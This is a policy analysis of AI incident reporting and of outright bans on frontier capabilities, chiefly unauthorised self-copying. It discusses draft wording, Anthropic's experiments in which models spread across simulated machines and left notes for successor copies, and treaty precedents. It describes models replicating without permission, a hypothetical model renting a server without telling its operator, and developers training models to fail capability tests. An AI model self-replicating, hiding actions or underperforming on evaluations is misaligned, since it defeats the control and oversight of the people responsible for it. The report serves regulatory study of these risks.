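Incident reporting would be the easiest gap to fill. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from punishment, so the industry learns from near misses as well as crashes. The new AI laws concentrate on serious incidents, but AISI and Anthropic published accounts of the 2026 hacking cases anyway. Anthropic's second search shows that a large developer can look for near misses in hundreds of millions of records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot outside assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

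These companies don't yet count incidents in the same way or divide them by the same measure of use. A regulator could require both, for example by asking for the number of unauthorised actions per million hours of unsupervised work, with separate figures for tests and real use. Those figures would show whether a new model took unauthorised actions more often than the last one, and whether it behaved better in tests than in real use, but they would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

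## Which frontier AI capabilities could be banned outright, and how would the ban be written?

The easiest frontier capability to ban is probably a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission. Hardly anyone would miss it, and a regulator could check whether a copy runs on a second machine without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But most proposals for such bans don't give the exact wording, and small changes in wording can make a ban too narrow to cover a criminal's computer worm or so broad that it takes every leading model off the market.

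### What the proposals would forbid

Campaigners call these bans "red lines". In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on a set of them, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on such a set.

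The two non-profits that run the campaign don't endorse particular red lines, but they give examples. Some forbid uses, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The campaign calls others "behaviours", although their wording often forbids a capability. One would prohibit developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A company would break that rule by building a model that could copy itself without authorization, even if the model never did.

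In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo in the organisers' polling.

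The statement would ban a research aim, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory was trying to build, and the laboratory could describe the same training run as work on a better coding assistant. The statement also doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would combine a ban on certain behaviours with pre-market approval. He told reporters, in remarks published by China Daily, that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define "safe", but people can specify some things it must never do. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) gave the US Senate a short list: copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Developers would have to prove before release that a system would not do these things, and a system that did one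 of them would be taken off the market immediately.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also used the language of red lines on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

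- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these specifies anything a model may not do. The first is a very loose performance standard, and the next two resemble the reporting and auditing duties in existing laws.

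| Proposal | What it targets | What would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call's examples | Uses, behaviours and some capabilities | For self-copying, building a model that can do it |
| Superintelligence statement | A research aim | Trying to build such a system |
| Russell's red lines | Behaviours | Releasing a system without proof, or the system doing the forbidden thing |
| Manchester Compact | No specific capability, behaviour or use | Undecided |

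Governments have so far preferred to ban uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern what people do with general-purpose AI, and that about half of the bans on use specify a way to detect a breach. A ban on an AI system's behaviour, by contrast, applies even when the user asks for that behaviour, and it can cover harm that no human intended.

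### Lines that a court could recognise

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight co-authors propose three tests for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply in every country and context. They accept that some of their examples fail these tests. Whether a model has given effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knew, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

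Unauthorised copying is easier to define in a ban than "power-seeking". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts the two and suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. An assistant that installs a better spreadsheet program might fit that description. Copying involves identifiable actions, so the grey area is smaller. The post proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then working through cases until little remains in between.

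### How close models are to copying themselves

The danger of AI models copying themselves comes more from small models that anyone can download than from the largest ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Anthropic's researchers got a version of Google's freely available Gemma 4 to run, though slowly, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

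In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to spread across a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026).

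Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, replied that the researchers had designed the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the models, they had told the models to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that GLM-5.2 would do as well on real devices. They matter less to someone drafting a ban, because a criminal could also launch a model and tell it to spread, and some cheap devices are badly protected.

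### Three ways to write the ban

A legislator could define the offence by its outcome, by the model's behaviour, or by a precursor, meaning a measurable ability the model would need first.

| Basis | Sample wording | Who could detect a breach, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "No company may develop a model that escapes human control by spreading copies of itself." | Everyone, once it has escaped |
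| Behaviour | "A model must not start a working copy of itself on another computer without permission." | The computer's owner or the model's operator, after the first copy |
| Precursor | "No company may release a model that can install a working copy of itself on a second machine in a standard test." | A testing laboratory, before release |

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* identifies a flaw in proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. If the offence is the disaster itself, nobody can enforce the law until the disaster has happened. Courts can tolerate vague definitions of ordinary crimes because society survives the courts' mistakes. A regulator could try to act earlier by arguing that a model is likely to escape, but it would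 need to estimate catastrophic risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The effect of the behaviour wording depends on whose permission counts. The Global Call's example requires "explicit human authorization", which a criminal could give. The table applies both that phrase and a rule requiring the computer owner's permission to four invented cases.

| Case | Breach if any human's approval is enough? | Breach if the computer's owner must approve? |
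|---|---|---|
| An engineer has a model install itself on her company's spare server, with the company's approval | No | No |
| A coding agent starts a second copy on a customer's server without asking | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal tells a model to spread across strangers' TV boxes | No | Yes |
| A model rents a server and installs itself there without telling its operator | Yes | Arguably no, because the server's owner rented it out willingly |

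The rule should require permission from both the computer's owner and the person responsible for the model, because requiring permission from only one of them would miss a case that the other requirement covers.

The drafter must also define a copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) requires a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. By that definition, as the title says, AI systems had already replicated themselves without human intervention. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the copying can persist and happen in different computing environments, so a system could meet the first definition but not the second. The phrase "same functions" leaves a loophole, because a model could install a compressed version of itself that is slightly worse at some tasks. The wording "a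 copy of itself or of any model with similar abilities" would close that loophole.

Even a well-drafted behaviour rule applies only once the first copy exists. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. If an authority then removed 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 or so would grow back to a million in 20 days. The rule could still deter companies and give police grounds to act, but detecting a breach would not be enough to stop the copying.

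### Banning the ability to copy

Regulators can apply a precursor rule before a model is released, and a partial test for self-replication already exists. AISI built RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers the separate skills a model would need to spread, such as obtaining computing power. A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all doesn't show that it can combine the skills, so a ban based on them would forbid some harmless models. It would also forbid useful ones, since people pay for agents that can rent servers and install software.

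A test of the whole process would be fairer to developers, but one attempt may understate the danger. In Anthropic's experiments, small models could leave notes for the copies that came after them. The first generation set up a working model 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations did so 84% of the time. The rule would have to specify how many generations the laboratory should test.

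It may also be too late for the simplest version of this rule. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole process in simplified tests. If a regulator adopted a test like that, the sample wording would forbid releasing many of the best models now in use. Anyone who already has GLM-5.2's weights would keep them. Z.ai signed the Global Call, though that doesn't commit it to the campaign's example on self-copying.

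A legislator could exempt models that run only on a company's own servers behind adequate safeguards. The rule would resemble the EU's ban on nudification, which works as a performance standard for general-purpose models. Alternatively, the ban could cover only the publication of weights, to target the models that are hardest to shut down. It would then also have to cover small models, which today's frontier laws leave out because they apply only above a threshold of training operations.

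### What nuclear agreements actually ban

The lawyer wants AI law to copy nuclear treaties and credits their success to banning precursors with exact thresholds. The lawyer's examples are tests with any nuclear yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These numbers are real, but they aren't treaty limits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that somebody might be able to make a bomb from about 8 kg of plutonium. Its figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235 content, so the total weight can be much greater. Neither figure limits what a country may own. Japan lawfully keeps more than eight tonnes of plutonium on its own territory, about 1,000 times the IAEA's figure. Inspectors check for missing material, and generally aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated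 plutonium within about a month.

The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose members agree to refuse most exports of such missiles. The 1996 test-ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, but its text does not define one or mention "zero yield", and the treaty has never come into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which contains the main ban, forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but does not define them.

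The nuclear comparison therefore supports a different design from the lawyer's, in which a broad rule against uncontrolled self-copying could be paired with technical tests that regulators update as models change. In the nuclear case, countries agreed on a broad prohibition, and inspectors developed precise thresholds for deciding what to check and how soon. AI inspectors would have a harder job, though, because stealing a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it can with plutonium.

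A better precedent for the lawyer's argument is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond 500 km. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. The exact threshold made the dispute easy to state, but the two sides still disagreed about the missile's range.

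### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been trying to write a ban of this kind for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning such weapons if nobody can adequately predict their effects or if they target people. For the rest, it proposed limiting what they target, where and for how long they operate, and how many attacks they make, and requiring that humans supervise them and be able to switch them off.

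Under this proposal, a navy could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but an army could not use a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line. A drone that hunts tanks would be legal within limits, even though tanks have people inside. But the same drone might need only a software change to hunt soldiers, so an inspector could not tell whether it was legal by examining it. And no one could tell from a strike whether a person had chosen the target.

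The UN talks run by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Governments took up the subject in November 2013 and have not produced a treaty, though in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The same forum banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. They had a narrow purpose, and armies could easily do without them. Autonomous weapons are already useful in war, so governments have more reason to argue over definitions. This suggests that governments could more easily agree to ban self-copying before anyone depends on it. But the talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly, and researchers expect small models to be able to copy themselves within months.

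### Rivals who don't sign

The Global Call's organisers answer doubts about whether rivals would cooperate with a list of treaties that countries agreed despite mistrust, but the record is mixed. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The organisers also cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller countries can act without the largest military powers, but in 2025 five members that border Russia, which never joined, began to withdraw.

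A country that unilaterally bans mines at least protects its people from its own mines. It would gain much less from a unilateral ban on self-copying models, because a model released elsewhere could spread to its computers. Bans on particular uses of AI depend less on what rival countries do. For example, the EU can stop employers in Europe from monitoring their workers' moods even if China allows it.

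The organisers propose an international body modelled on the IAEA to verify compliance. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said in September 2026 that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. That could hinder Burnham too, though he could ask existing institutes to do the independent checks.

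### When one failure can't be undone

AI researchers disagree about red lines. One former researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. For example, a test on eight simulated machines is concrete, but a model could fail it and still spread another way.

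Companies also adapt to a threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, point to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly avoid a ban by training a model to fail the standard capability test. Interviewees also warned that a threshold set too early could hold back useful work. A ban on unauthorised copying would hold back little, because it would still allow authorised copying. The loss from banning superintelligence could be very large, because superintelligence might cure diseases that people cannot. The Future of Life Institute replies that other AI tools could still bring great benefits.

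If regulators took Russell's demand for proof literally, even a ban on one behaviour would keep nearly every advanced model off the market. According to the OECD site's post, the developers of many current systems "probably" cannot prove that those systems will stay within a red line, partly because nobody can trace how a model reaches its decisions. AISI has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

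Supporters accept that consequence. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not developers know how to reach it, as with nuclear power stations. The argument is strongest where a single failure would do permanent harm, because a regulator could not learn from the first accident and tighten the rule.

In the earlier worked example, a test had to pass fewer than about 36% of unsafe systems to be better than a ban. If an unsafe system caused 2 million in harm instead of 200, that limit would fall to about one in 28,000. To be 95% confident that the test met this limit, the regulator would have to see it reject about 84,000 unsafe systems in a row. No regulator will have that many to test, so a ban would be the only defensible choice.

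The same arithmetic would justify banning almost anything that someone could imagine causing a large enough disaster, so supporters still need evidence that the harm could happen. If a rival released the banned system untested, the countries that had obeyed the ban would suffer the same harm and get none of the benefits.
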